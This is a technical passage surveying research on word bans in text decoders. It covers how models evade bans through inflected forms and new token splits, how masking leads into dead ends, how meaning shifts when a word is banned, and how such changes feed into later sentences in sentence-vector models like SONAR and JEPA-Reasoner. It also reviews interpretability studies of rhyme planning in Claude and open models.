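The model could easily replace about a quarter of its content words, presumably because it already had a close alternative for each. The next 40% or so were hard to replace. A penalty of 3 divides a word's odds by about 20, so a word with a probability of 95% would still have a probability of about 49%. The words that remained under this penalty were roughly those to which the decoder had assigned a probability near 100%.

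The strictest version of beam filtering bans words outright by dropping every candidate that completes a banned word. Under this ban, BLEU fell to 8.7 and COMET to 0.062. But 9% of the banned words still appeared, presumably with different capitalization or a different token split.

Few developers would ban every content word in a sentence, and a typical ban list would affect only one or two. When Jon and colleagues used the trained method to ban a single word per sentence, BLEU fell only from 46.5 to 45.4 and COMET from 0.599 to 0.558. But they banned the word the model had been least sure of, which should be the easiest to replace.

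### Other forms of the same word

In the second test, Jon and colleagues simulated a user who marks words as mistranslated by banning the words in the first translation that did not appear in the reference translation. On a standard set of news sentences, the trained method raised BLEU from 30.9 to 38.5, but COMET fell from 0.607 to 0.597. Part of the BLEU gain comes from the ban list itself, because the banned words were chosen by checking them against the reference.

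Only 9% of the banned words still appeared with their exact spelling, but 34% appeared in some form of the same lemma. So for every banned word the model wrote as spelled, it wrote almost three others in a different form.

Jon and colleagues tried to fix this by training another model on stems, the parts of words that remain when the endings are removed. This model was worse at avoiding banned words by either count, as the survival rate rose to 22% for words as spelled and 39% for lemmas. BLEU was also lower, at 36.9. They describe the result as a partial success because the gap between the two rates narrowed from 25 percentage points to 17, but it narrowed only because more words survived as spelled.

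Blocking related forms during generation works much better. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in Italian on Taboo, a game in which a player describes a target word without using five forbidden words. With either of two kinds of ban on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, none of the 194 descriptions contained a forbidden word or a related form.

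The first kind masked every token that shared a beginning with a forbidden stem, which blocked far too many tokens. One card forbade "per la miseria", an exclamation that contains the Italian words for "for" and "the", so the program masked 2,171 tokens. The second kind waited until the model had completed a word, then compared its stem with the forbidden ones. If it matched one, the program returned to the start of the word and blocked the token that had begun it. This check should work equally well on a SONAR decoder, because it needs only the text written so far. Instructing a model to avoid a word is less reliable. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B disobeyed such instructions in 5% to 44% of samples, depending on how strongly it favored the word.

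### What appears in place of the banned word

Costa-jussà and colleagues used bans to remove insults that a translation model had added by mistake. If the translation contained a word from a toxicity list and the source did not, the program banned that word and translated the sentence again. The following table shows examples from their Catalan translations and Jon and colleagues' Czech ones.

| Outcome | Banned word or source phrase | What the model wrote |
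|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "bodyguard" | "osobní strážce" (personal guard) |
| Inflected form | "pěstoval" (cultivated) | "pěstuje" (cultivates) |
| Respelling | "diskusi" (discussion) | "diskuzi" |
| New token split | "porqueria" (filth), as "por", "quer", "ia" | "porqueria", as "por", "qu", "eria" |
| Violation | "Assam" | "Assam" |
| Different meaning | "zadržovacích" (detention) | "zajateckých" (prisoner-of-war) |
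| Deletion | an insult added to "swole women" | "les dones" (women) |
| Nonsense | an insult added to "a hearing-impaired girl" | "una noia de l'herring" |

The Czech examples come from the trained method, which can fail to follow its list. A mask would have stopped "Assam" unless the decoder spelled it another way. But "porqueria" got past an actual ban through a different token split. That ban cut the number of toxic Catalan translations from 231 to 21, and "porqueria" accounts for 18 of those 21. *Most Language Models can be Poets too* (2023), which describes a tool for writing under such restrictions, also reports that models sometimes assemble a word from pieces when they could have used a single token.

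An inflected form can evade the ban and also change the meaning. The sentence with "pěstoval" reports a claim that the late singer Michael Jackson cultivated some of his eccentricities to annoy the media. With the past tense banned, the translation uses the present tense, as if Jackson were still alive. Someone who counted only lemmas would classify this as an evasion and miss the change of tense.

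The sentence about Assam contains a more serious error. The source reports that the Indian government set up detention camps there, but after the ban, the Czech translation has prisoner-of-war camps instead. The new phrase is grammatical and fits the context, so a reader without the original would have little reason to doubt it. The model also respelled Prime Minister Narendra Modi's name in that sentence, from "Modiho" to "Módího", which satisfied the ban without removing the name.

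A ban can also correct the content if the banned word was a mistake. The model had translated "a plump father" as "a stupid father", and with "estúpid" banned it wrote "robust", which Costa-jussà and colleagues count as correct. The ban could help because the source sentence still contained the right meaning. A ban could also correct a decoder that chose the wrong word for a SONAR vector, if the vector contained the right meaning. But it would be unlikely to help if the model had predicted the wrong vector.

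Most of these differences don't show up in average scores. When Costa-jussà and colleagues translated English speech into other languages, their ban lowered BLEU only from 22.31 to 22.28. Fewer than 0.5% of the translations had contained an added insult, so even a ban that ruined every sentence it changed would barely have affected the average. Researchers have to look at the affected sentences separately to find out what a ban does.

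### Paraphrases on purpose

Hu and colleagues built PARABANK, a collection of paraphrases for 79.5 million English sentences, largely with word bans. People rated how close each output was in meaning to the original English sentence, from 0 to 100, and marked any that were ungrammatical or made no sense. The table shows the averages for 400 sentences translated from Czech.

| Words banned | Similarity | Grammatical and meaningful |
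|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6 | 81.8% |
| The original's first three words, only at the start | 78.7 | 82.5% |
| One common word | 76.1 | 76.5% |
| Three common words | 66.7 | 65.5% |

One ban cost only 3.6 points of similarity, while three cost almost 13. Even without a ban, the translations scored only about 80.

Bans hurt short sentences more. Three bans lowered the average from 76.6 to 59.9 for sentences of five tokens, and from 83.2 to 70.8 for sentences of twenty. A longer sentence gives the decoder more ways to rephrase, and more of its words stay the same. This suggests that bans could hurt Coconut's answers, which are often only a few tokens long.

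Banning words can lower the quality of the output. With "occur" banned, "How often do earthquakes occur?" became "How often are earthquakes happening?" With "often" banned too, it became "What frequency do earthquakes happen?", which is understandable but ungrammatical. Hu and colleagues also trained a model to rewrite English sentences directly. Under various restrictions, it turned "Hey, it's nothing to be ashamed of" into "Hey, you don't have to be ashamed", but also into "Hey, there's nothing you can do about it", which changes the meaning.

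PARABANK doesn't show what a decoder writes when a name or number is forbidden, because Hu and colleagues banned only lower-case words made of letters. They also excluded the rarest words. Their results therefore cover only the part of the vocabulary where synonyms are easiest to find.

### Words without a paraphrase

Replacing a name usually requires a description. To avoid "Assam", for example, a writer could refer to India's main tea-growing state. The source sentence doesn't contain that fact, so the decoder would have to supply it from its training. Jon and colleagues note that the only simple way around this ban was to know the Czech spelling of the name.

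Exact numbers can be just as hard to replace. Jon and colleagues' model had to translate "two-thirds majority" without the Czech adjective for "two-thirds", and it used the banned word anyway. "A majority of two in three" would have preserved the meaning, but people don't normally write that. "A large majority" is more natural but omits the threshold. The ban was accidental and arose because the reference translation used "needed" instead of naming the fraction.

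Technical terms are hard to replace because specialists define them to distinguish cases that ordinary language does not. "Murder" and "manslaughter" both describe unlawful killings, so a decoder is likely to give them similar scores after "convicted of", even though a defendant's sentence may depend on the difference. Often the only safe substitute is a definition, which is longer and would rarely have appeared in that position in the decoder's training data.

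### How masking leads into dead ends

*(G)I-DLE* (2025) explains that, for a single token, masking gives the same probabilities as sampling without the mask and discarding any draw of the banned token. The two methods differ for a whole sentence, because masking does not make the decoder any less likely to write an opening that has no good ending without the banned word.

*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that writes two letters, each either A or B with equal probability. If "AA" is forbidden, the other three sequences should each have a probability of one third. But a mask acts only after the first A, when B is the only letter left, so "AB" gets a probability of one half and the other two get one quarter each. If the model would instead write B after A only once in 10,000 times, "AB" should almost never appear, but the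 mask would still produce it half the time.

The same thing can happen to a sentence. Suppose a vector represents two leaders shaking hands, and a developer bans "hands". Without the ban, to use invented numbers, the decoder follows "The leaders" with "shook" 91% of the time and "exchanged a handshake" 9%. After "shook", it writes "hands" 99% of the time and "their heads" 1%.

| Sentence | No ban | Token-by-token mask | Whole sentences without "hands" |
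|---|---|---|---|
| "The leaders shook hands." | 90.1% | 0% | 0% |
| "The leaders exchanged a handshake." | 9% | 9% | 90.8% |
| "The leaders shook their heads." | 0.9% | 91% | 9.2% |

The vector is the same in all three columns, and the decoder has a good paraphrase available. The mask misses the paraphrase because the decoder has already written "shook" by the time the ban takes effect. Choosing among whole sentences recovers it, because a sentence that was very unlikely from the start stays unlikely compared with the others.

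Beam search, SONAR's default, may avoid this dead end by keeping both openings, but only if the program scores them properly. If it drops the candidate with "hands" and leaves the other scores alone, the handshake beats "shook their heads" by 9% to 0.9%. If it applies the mask before the softmax, "their" is the only word left after "shook", so its probability rises to 100%. "Shook their heads" then scores 91% and beats the handshake. Masking before the softmax rather than after it can therefore make the ban produce the opposite message instead of a paraphrase.

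Jon and colleagues' results are consistent with this. With about 30% of the banned words still produced, BLEU was 26.8 when the penalty applied only to completing a word, 32.5 when it applied to every piece, which discourages the decoder from starting the word at all, and 33.9 when the program dropped whole candidates. But the methods didn't let exactly the same words through, so dead ends may explain only part of the difference.

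Melcer and colleagues also ran a harsher test. They asked Mistral 7B, an open language model, to write short texts without a particular vowel, and had people rate the quality from 1 to 5. The texts averaged 4.68 when nothing enforced the rule and 3.56 when a mask did. With the letter "i" masked, the model explained how to tie a "necktube" and gave lengths in "unches" because it could not spell "inches".

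The simplest way to choose among whole sentences is to generate them without a ban until one avoids the word. If a decoder avoids the word 5% of the time, this takes 20 attempts on average, but at 0.1% it takes 1,000. Instead of starting over, Melcer and colleagues' own method returns to an earlier point in the text, usually a recent one where the model's prediction was uncertain. It scored 4.52 for quality and ran the model about four times per token of output. Welleck and colleagues describe other methods that look ahead before choosing a word. Banning a vowel is much more restrictive than banning a word, so an ordinary ban list would reduce quality less and require less extra computation.

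### Checking whether the meaning survived

One test of whether two sentences make the same assertion is whether each entails the other. A sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "The committee rejected the plan" and "The committee turned down the plan" pass this test. Checking only one direction isn't enough. The Catalan translation of "I think swole women are the worst" dropped the adjective and became a claim about all women, which entails the original but isn't entailed by it.

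Entailment is less useful for questions and orders, which aren't true or false. It also depends on context, since "She resigned" entails "Anna resigned" only if the context shows that "she" is Anna. And it can miss a change of tone, such as the disapproval lost when "regime" becomes "government".

Hu and colleagues' ratings offer some evidence on whether people care about the direction of entailment. In translations from French, they banned a word and required a listed alternative. Sentences with an equivalent word scored 77.2 for similarity, while those with the two kinds of one-way entailment scored 75.7 and 69.8. But the first kind scored lower than the equivalents only on five-token sentences and scored higher on all the longer ones. Readers may not notice or mind a slightly broader or narrower word when the rest of a long sentence is intact.

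A program can also compare sentence vectors. *GRS* (Dehghan, Kumar and Golab, 2022) simplifies text by banning difficult words, such as "massive" and "announcement", from a paraphrase, and it rejects any result whose vector has a cosine similarity below 0.7 with the original's. This is fast and needs no human raters, but a threshold of 0.7 allows large losses. In the paper's illustration, the program also deletes a clause about 25 Nepalese Sherpa guides buried under ice, and the shortened sentence passes. That may be acceptable in a simplified text, but it would be a content change under a word ban.

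Similarity scores are also poor at detecting small differences that matter, such as a changed name. Matching sentences by SONAR's own vectors picked the wrong one about 15% of the time when the candidates included near copies of the right sentence. A researcher who used SONAR's encoder to check its decoder might miss the same distinctions that the decoder missed.

Human raters can take context and tone into account, but they are slow and differ in their judgments. Hu and colleagues collected at least three ratings per paraphrase and excluded raters who too often gave an exact copy of the original less than full marks. To cover the whole collection, they trained a program to predict the ratings. The rank correlation between its predictions and the human scores was only 0.53 for the Czech data and 0.63 for the French, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

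Candussio and colleagues instead asked people to guess the target word from each description. They guessed correctly 38.1% of the time when the program had blocked the forbidden words and 23.4% when the model had only been told to avoid them. People didn't guess from descriptions written without any restriction, so these figures don't measure how much information the ban removed. When Gemma guessed, the target was among its ten most likely answers for 24.7% of its own unrestricted descriptions and about 17% of those written under a ban. Some descriptions were entirely wrong. With its forbidden words blocked, Gemma described semolina as a small drop of liquid, often salty, like a tear or light rain.

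A guessing game tests whether readers can identify the subject of a text, but not what the text says about it. Readers could easily guess "committee" from a sentence that turned the committee's rejection into an approval. For most uses of a ban, raters need to see the sentence the decoder would have written without the ban. Someone shown only the Czech sentence about prisoner-of-war camps in Assam could confirm that it was fluent, but not that it was about the same camps.

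## Does a ban change the sentences that come afterwards?

A ban changes later sentences only if the altered text is fed back into the model. Some models continue from the vectors they predicted, so the rest of the plan stays the same and may no longer fit what the reader has seen. Others take the written text as input, either as tokens or as a newly encoded vector, so one substitute word can change everything that follows.

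### Two ways to continue a text

Suppose a model has predicted a sentence vector v̂(n), and the decoder has turned it into the sentence s(n). To predict the next vector, the model needs an input that represents the sentence it has just produced. A program can supply the predicted vector or encode the written sentence again:

Predicted vector: v̂(n+1) = f(v(1), …, v(n−1), v̂(n))

Re-encoded text: v̂(n+1) = f(v(1), …, v(n−1), encode(s(n)))

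A ban changes s(n) but not v̂(n), so it can affect the next prediction only if the program re-encodes the text.

In this invented example, a model plans three sentences about an offer for a family's house. A developer has banned "sister" but not "sisters", and the decoder writes "brother" instead.

| Sentence | No ban | Ban, predicted vectors fed back | Ban, text re-encoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anna's sister turned down the offer. | Anna's brother turned down the offer. | Anna's brother turned down the offer. |
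| 2 | She thought the price was too low. | She thought the price was too low. | He thought the price was too low. |
| 3 | The sisters kept the house. | The sisters kept the house. | Anna and her brother kept the house. |

When the model continues from its predicted vectors, the second sentence keeps its wording but changes its meaning. "She" now seems to refer to Anna, so the text attributes the opinion to the wrong person. The third sentence mentions sisters whom the story never introduced. Re-encoding produces a consistent story, but the error has spread to all three sentences, and a reader cannot notice it.

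The result would be different if the decoder had written "sibling". With predicted vectors, "she" and "the sisters" would still fit, and the story would keep its facts. With re-encoding, the new vector might no longer encode that the sibling is a woman, so the next sentence could begin with "He". Feeding back predicted vectors therefore works better when the substitute is close in meaning to the banned word, while re-encoding at least keeps the text consistent when the meaning changes more.

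Banning "sisters" as well wouldn't guarantee a match. SONAR's decoder generates each sentence without access to the others, so it could produce "brother" in the first sentence and "siblings" in the third.

Even without a ban, it matters whether the model continues from the predicted vector or re-encodes the decoded sentence if the vector averages two meanings. Suppose the decoder writes "The committee rejected the plan" from a vector that lies between a rejection and a postponement. If the model continues from the predicted vector, its input still contains both possibilities, and its next sentence may describe a new date for the vote. Re-encoding the sentence would leave only the rejection in the input. If a ban on "rejected" made the decoder write "postponed", re-encoding would leave only the postponement.

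### Which systems feed the text back

The Large Concept Model appears to generate each new vector from the vectors it has already predicted rather than from the decoded text. Barrault and colleagues describe decoding as the final step, after the model has produced its sequence of vectors. The same sequence can also be decoded into a second language, which also suggests this, since it would not work if each vector depended on the text written from the one before.

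The example program in mimir-lcm's *Model Card for Mimir-1.6B*, which accompanies a 2026 multilingual version of the model, works in the same order. It passes the prompt's vectors to Meta's two-tower generator and runs the SONAR decoder only after the generator has produced the complete sequence of new vectors. The program doesn't give the generator a text encoder or decoder, so the generator can presumably feed back only its own vectors.

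To stop the model from repeating itself, the program ends generation when two consecutive predicted vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.9. This check also doesn't use the decoded text, so if a ban made the decoder write the same sentence from two quite different vectors, the repetition would stay.

SONAR-LLM's released generation program re-encodes every sentence. It keeps up to four versions of the text in progress. For each version, it adds noise to the model's last hidden state to get four slightly different sentence vectors, decodes them, and re-encodes the resulting sentences. It adds these new vectors to the history and keeps the four versions with the highest total scores from the decoder.

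A ban can therefore affect which vector the program keeps for the current sentence, as well as what comes next. If the decoder can express a vector only awkwardly without the banned word, that vector may get a low score, and the program may keep another instead. This can happen only if the program scores sentences with the decoder's original probabilities, not the masked ones. The effect resembles the full conditioning described earlier, but the program chooses only among small variations on the same prediction.

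The same program stops when the last re-encoded vector in every version is nearly identical to the vector for "End of sequence." Unlike a ban on the words of the Large Concept Model's end marker, a ban on "sequence" could keep the model from stopping before its limit of 32 sentences.

It is less clear which route SONAR-LLM's published experiments used. Training doesn't show what happens when the model writes its own text, because the next input in training is always the vector of the true sentence. *SONAR-LLM* describes a stopping rule that checks the predicted vector, which the released program doesn't do, so the experiments may have used a different procedure from the released one.

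CALM packs four tokens into each vector. After writing those four tokens, it uses a small network to combine their embeddings into the next input. A substitute word can therefore affect the next vector, at most four tokens later. Shao and colleagues found that performance fell noticeably when they used the predicted vectors as input instead, because the model had difficulty extracting the meaning from such a compact form.

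*Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (Borazjanizadeh and McClelland, 2025) describes a model called Thought Gestalt, which writes each sentence token by token. It then computes a vector for the sentence from its own hidden state at the end-of-sentence marker, without a separate encoder. Earlier sentences influence later ones only through a memory of up to 40 of these vectors. If a ban leads the model to substitute a word, the substitute is already in the sentence when the model computes the vector. It will presumably affect later sentences, but only to the extent that the vector records the difference.

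In its answer phase, Coconut works like an ordinary language model, with each answer token becoming input for the next. The thoughts no longer change. This feedback matters little if the answer is a single number. In a longer answer, a ban might leave the model to continue from thoughts that point to 42 and text that contains 40, and Coconut's design doesn't determine which would have more influence.

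### JEPA-Reasoner

In *JEPA-Reasoner*, Liu, Chen and Woodruff (2026) aim to keep written text from ever affecting the reasoning. They argue that an ordinary language model is fragile because it reasons and writes in a single process, so one badly chosen word becomes part of the input for every later step. In their system, one network, the Reasoner, produces a complete chain of vectors before a second network, the Talker, turns it into text.

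The Reasoner reads the tokens of the question and outputs a vector. The program scales this vector to a length of one and feeds it back as the next input. The Reasoner never converts its vectors into token probabilities. Coconut also feeds vectors back, but it uses the same network to write the answer.

Liu and colleagues first train the Reasoner as an ordinary language model. They then remove the layer that scores tokens and train the network to predict the next token's vector instead of the token itself. The loss is

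L = 4 × (1 − cos(predicted vector, target vector))

The target vectors come from a copy of the model's token embeddings that changes slowly during training. This stops the model from making the task trivial by giving every token nearly the same vector. After the Reasoner is trained and frozen, the Talker learns to reconstruct the original tokens from the Reasoner's vectors.

The following formulas describe how the finished system generates text, with r for the reasoning vectors and x for the written tokens:

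r(t) = f(r(t−1))

x(t) ~ g(r(t), x(1), …, x(t−1))

The Reasoner's function f takes no written tokens as input. Liu and colleagues conclude that the derivative of each later reasoning vector with respect to a written token is zero, so a mistake by the Talker can't affect later reasoning. The same argument applies to a word ban, because masking a word changes only g.

How much a substitute token affects the rest of the text depends on the Talker. Mono-Talker generates all the tokens in one pass and doesn't use its own output as input, so banning one token should leave the others unchanged. Dual-Talker generates one token at a time and uses the earlier tokens as input, so a substitute can change the later wording but not the reasoning behind it.

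The experiment closest to a ban tested what the Talker does when its text conflicts with the Reasoner's vectors. Liu and colleagues gave Dual-Talker the first ten tokens of a passage about Francis Bacon and vectors from a passage about Jean-Paul Sartre, and the Talker soon switched to writing about Sartre. When they replaced the opening tokens with a random string and kept the correct vectors, the text was still largely coherent, although the name "Richardson" appeared by mistake. When they replaced the vectors with random noise, the text was incoherent.

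This suggests that if a ban forced a wrong word, the Talker would soon return to the original plan, as in the column of the house example where "she" and "the sisters" no longer fit. But the evidence is weak because the experiment used only two passages, both from the training data.

A test on family trees of letters shows more precisely what could go wrong. Liu and colleagues trained a small Reasoner to find the route from the top of a tree to a given letter, where each letter branches into two others. The Reasoner and a Mono-Talker that saw only the vectors for the route together found exactly the right route 99.87% of the time. The vectors often resembled a mixture of the correct letter and the other letter on the same branch, and the correct letter contributed more in 99.89% of cases.

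In one of the paper's trees, N branches into L and O, O branches into A and M, and M branches into K and C. The route from N to K is N, O, M, K. If a developer banned "O", the Talker would probably write "L", because L is the other letter in the mixture. The rest of the route would stay the same, giving N, L, M, K, which is invalid because L does not lead to M. An ordinary language model that had written "L" would more likely continue with one of L's own branches, giving a valid route that ends at the wrong letter.

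Liu and colleagues also tested the system on GSM8K, the grade-school arithmetic problems used to evaluate Coconut. They compared it with an ordinary model trained on the same data. Both models had about 0.9 billion parameters, and each prompt included either five or eight worked examples before the problem.

| Model | Five examples | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 20.7% | 20.8% |
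| JEPA-Reasoner with Mono-Talker | 39.4% | 51.9% |

With eight examples, JEPA-Reasoner also beat Llama 3.2 1B, which scored 44.4% with written reasoning. Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to separating the reasoning from the writing. But the two models in their own comparison also had different training objectives, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain comes from keeping written errors out of the reasoning.

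Because of this isolation, a ban could leave the final answer correct but make the written arithmetic no longer support it. In the problem about John's grass, a ban on "12" could lead an ordinary model to the wrong answer. If JEPA-Reasoner had planned the correct steps, its Talker might replace "12" with "10" and write "10/4=3" and then "100×3=300", which is still the right answer.

In another test, the researchers added random noise to the vectors of JEPA-Reasoner and Coconut while each model completed sequences built from nested rules. At the highest noise level, JEPA-Reasoner's accuracy fell from 45.9% to 44.7% and Coconut's from 37.4% to 36.3%. Both models lost about one percentage point, though Liu and colleagues present the result as evidence that JEPA-Reasoner, which was more accurate to begin with, is more robust.

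Protecting the reasoning doesn't make a paraphrase more likely. The Reasoner learns to predict the vectors of particular tokens, so its chain probably determines much of the wording as well as the meaning, as CALM's vectors do. A banned word may therefore have no good substitute in that position.

### Measuring the disturbance

Researchers could measure how much a ban would feed back by adapting a test that Barrault and colleagues use for another purpose. They first measure the squared distance between the model's predicted vector v̂ and the vector v of the sentence that actually comes next in the document. Then they decode the prediction, encode the resulting sentence and measure again:

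Distance before decoding = ‖v̂ − v‖²

Distance after re-encoding = ‖encode(decode(v̂)) − v‖²

A model can predict a vector that no real sentence would have. Barrault and colleagues expect the decoder to move such a vector towards the nearest plausible sentence, which would make the two distances differ. The table shows their results for the regression and two-tower versions of the Large Concept Model.

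| Text | Regression, before | Regression, after | Two-tower, before | Two-tower, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short stories | 0.177 | 0.237 | 0.233 | 0.231 |
| Web pages | 0.204 | 0.261 | 0.265 | 0.261 |
| Wikipedia | 0.229 | 0.283 | 0.307 | 0.297 |
| Books | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.267 | 0.267 |

Converting the regression version's vectors to text increases their distance from the true vectors by between a quarter and a third, but the distance hardly changes for the two-tower version. The regression vectors start closer to the true ones than the two-tower vectors do, but lose most or all of that advantage after conversion. This fits the explanation that regression averages several possible sentences.

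These figures measure the vector's distance from the true next sentence, so they don't show how far the vector moves. It can move a long way and still end up equally far from that sentence. For the two-tower version on web pages, the square roots of the two averages are 0.515 and 0.511, so by the triangle inequality the typical movement could be anywhere from 0.004 to 1.03.

To measure the effect of a ban, a researcher would decode the same vector with and without it, encode both sentences and compare them directly:

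Disturbance = ‖encode(decode with ban(v̂)) − encode(decode(v̂))‖²

This number is exactly how much the ban changes the next input in a system that re-encodes its text. It's zero if the ban doesn't change the sentence. In a system that continues from predicted vectors, the ban doesn't change the next input, but the number could still indicate how much the text differs from the plan.

To interpret the size of the disturbance, a researcher could apply the same formula to pairs of sentences with a known relationship. Some pairs could be paraphrases, with "rejected" replaced by "turned down", for example, and others could differ in content, with "rejected" replaced by "approved". The scores for the two groups may overlap, because SONAR's vectors also reflect wording and SONAR often fails to distinguish nearly identical sentences with different meanings. A small disturbance would therefore not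 prove that the ban had preserved the meaning.

A small change in the input can also have a large effect on the next sentence. The researcher could check this by giving the model each re-encoded vector and comparing the two predictions. With a diffusion model, both runs would need the same random numbers.

### The next turn of a conversation

Chat programs usually store a conversation as text and give it to the model again with each new message, so the altered text normally becomes input even if the model didn't use it while writing. The Large Concept Model would encode its earlier answer like any other input, and JEPA-Reasoner's Reasoner would read the answer's tokens as part of the new question. If the altered answer said that Anna's brother turned down the offer, the model would start its next round of reasoning from that statement.

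Another test by Liu and colleagues gives some idea of how well the Reasoner handles faulty input. They replaced up to 30% of the tokens in a sequence with wrong ones and had JEPA-Reasoner and an ordinary model continue the sequence for four steps. The table shows the share of symbols each model got right.

| Wrong input tokens | Model | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
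| 0% | Ordinary model | 92.3% | 91.8% | 61.9% | 68.6% |
| 0% | JEPA-Reasoner | 91.9% | 74.1% | 57.2% | 66.5% |
| 30% | Ordinary model | 64.0% | 54.4% | 40.1% | 45.2% |
| 30% | JEPA-Reasoner | 60.6% | 49.2% | 42.0% | 48.7% |

JEPA-Reasoner lost a smaller share of its accuracy at three of the four steps, but its accuracy still dropped considerably. The separation protects the Reasoner from errors in the Talker's output but not from errors in the text that the Reasoner reads.

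A ban would usually change far fewer than 30% of the tokens. But this test used random wrong tokens. A decoder's substitute tends to fit its context, which could make it harder for the model to discount. Liu and colleagues also point out that replacing a keyword does more damage than replacing a connecting word, and people are more likely to ban keywords.

A developer could avoid some of this by storing the predicted vectors between turns instead of the text. The model would then continue from its original plan, in which Anna has a sister. But the user has read only the text, which contains the substitute "brother", and might ask, "Why did her brother turn it down?" The model would have to reconcile that question with a history that contains no brother.

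## Do ordinary language models respond to bans differently?

When a ban makes an ordinary language model use a substitute word, the model takes that word as input before it computes what comes next. The ban can therefore redirect the rest of a sentence or a whole chain of written reasoning, whereas it can't redirect continuous thoughts or change a sentence vector. But some ordinary models also plan later words before writing them, and a ban doesn't erase those plans.

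### One sentence in both kinds of model

Suppose two models are about to write "The committee rejected the plan because it cost too much." A developer has banned "rejected", and in both models the next most likely word is "approved". The table shows what might happen.

| Stage | Ordinary model | Sentence-vector model |
|---|---|---|
| Before the sentence | Hidden states that score the next token and may hint at later ones | One vector for the whole sentence, including the reason |
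| After "The committee" | Writes "approved" | Writes "approved" |
| Input for the next word | The story so far, ending in "The committee approved" | The same vector, plus "The committee approved" |
| Likely ending | "the plan because it would cut traffic." | "the plan because it cost too much." |

The ordinary model writes a coherent report of the wrong decision, but the sentence-vector model gives a reason that contradicts the stated decision, which might alert the reader. If the next most likely word had been "turned", both models could have written "turned down" and finished the report correctly.

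The two models differ less than the table suggests, because an ordinary model also keeps its earlier hidden states, which a later word can't change. If those states already represent the committee's reason, the model can still use them after it has written "approved". The size of the difference therefore depends on how much of a sentence an ordinary model works out in advance.

### How Claude plans a rhyme

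The best-known evidence of such planning comes from a 2025 study by Anthropic of its own model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

To find out when the model had chosen "rabbit", the researchers used a transcoder, an extra network that breaks a model's internal activity into features. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. They traced back what had influenced the final word and found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line.

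When they suppressed the "rabbit" features there, Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's the plan?* that the comparison with "like" also disappeared. The planned word had shaped the words before it as well as the ending.

The researchers also tried suppressing both planned words and adding a feature for "green" at each position in the prompt. This changed the ending only when they did it at the line break. In a test on 25 random poems, adding a planned-word feature made Claude end its line with that word 70% of the time. This figure measures how often the intervention worked, not how often Claude plans. According to *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), the researchers found planned-word features in only about half of the poems, either because the transcoder missed some or because Claude doesn't always plan.

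A newer method suggests that Claude Opus 4.6, a more recent model, plans too. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one network to describe a model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. On a simple couplet, the descriptions showed Opus 4.6 planning to end with "rabbit". This is weaker evidence than the suppression experiment, because a description alone doesn't show that the plan controls the line.

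### Suppressing a plan is not banning a word

Suppressing the "rabbit" features changes what Claude is working towards before it starts the line. A word ban would act much later. The features would stay active at the line break, so Claude would presumably still write "His hunger was like a starving" before the mask removed "rabbit". At that point, "habit" would rhyme but make little sense, and "hare" would make sense but not rhyme. The ban would therefore probably spoil the couplet, whereas suppressing the features only changed it.

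Maar and colleagues make the same distinction between changing a model's internal representations and constraining its output. In a sentence-vector model, the equivalent of Anthropic's intervention would be editing the vector, whereas a word ban only masks the decoder's output. The rhyme study therefore shows that an ordinary model can have a plan that a ban doesn't directly change, but it doesn't show how the model would respond to the ban.

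Here Claude also chose the word "rabbit" before building a meaning around it, whereas the claim about late bans assumes that the meaning comes first. A ban on "rabbit" would therefore remove the one part that was already fixed.

A plan can make paraphrasing harder even when it extends only one word ahead. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) had Qwen-3 models continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The largest model they examined in detail, with 14 billion parameters, wrote "an" because it was already planning "accountant". When the researchers switched off the planning features, the models correctly produced "an" less often. The smallest models always wrote "a".

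If a developer banned "accountant", the 14-billion-parameter model would still write "an" first. "Bookkeeper" might be the closest substitute, but it can't follow "an". "Auditor" fits the grammar but is a different job.

### How far other models plan

Researchers disagree about how common this kind of planning is. Maar and colleagues found signs of it in all 23 open models they tested, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference in hidden states between lines with one rhyme and lines with another, then added that difference at a single position near the end of a poem's first line. In one poem, this changed Gemma2 9B's line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

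To check whether the words before the rhyme had also adapted, they removed the first line and had the model fill in the missing final word. The model produced the intended rhyme more often than expected by chance, even though it could no longer see the first line.

All the models responded to changes at the last word of the first line, while changes at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. A model can look back at the last word when it needs a rhyme, without having chosen an ending in advance. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found that most open models do this. They replaced the hidden state at the line break with one from a poem that had a different rhyme. At the most effective layer, this made Gemma-3-27B switch to the new rhyme 63% of the time, but it had almost no effect on Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. A simple classifier could read information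 about the coming rhyme from the line break in those models too, but they didn't use it.

Smaller models seem to plan even less. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025), Gemma-2-2B completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The features for "habit" influenced the output only at the last word. But the same model sometimes planned when writing code. In a program that sorts pairs by their second element, it wrote a comma because it was planning to write "1" a few tokens later.

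Jacopin's experiments come closer to showing what happens after a forced substitution. He tried to plant a rhyme word at the line break in small models, but the models usually wrote it as the first word of the next line. With one transcoder for Gemma 2 2B, this happened in 703 of 720 lines when he also suppressed the original rhyme. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which starts with the planted word and still ends with the poem's own rhyme.

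Forcing a word at the start of a line therefore didn't necessarily stop the model from reaching its original rhyme. The model could reach it without a plan because the first line was still in its context. Jacopin doesn't treat his results as a refutation of the Claude study, since his models were far smaller and his transcoders less detailed.

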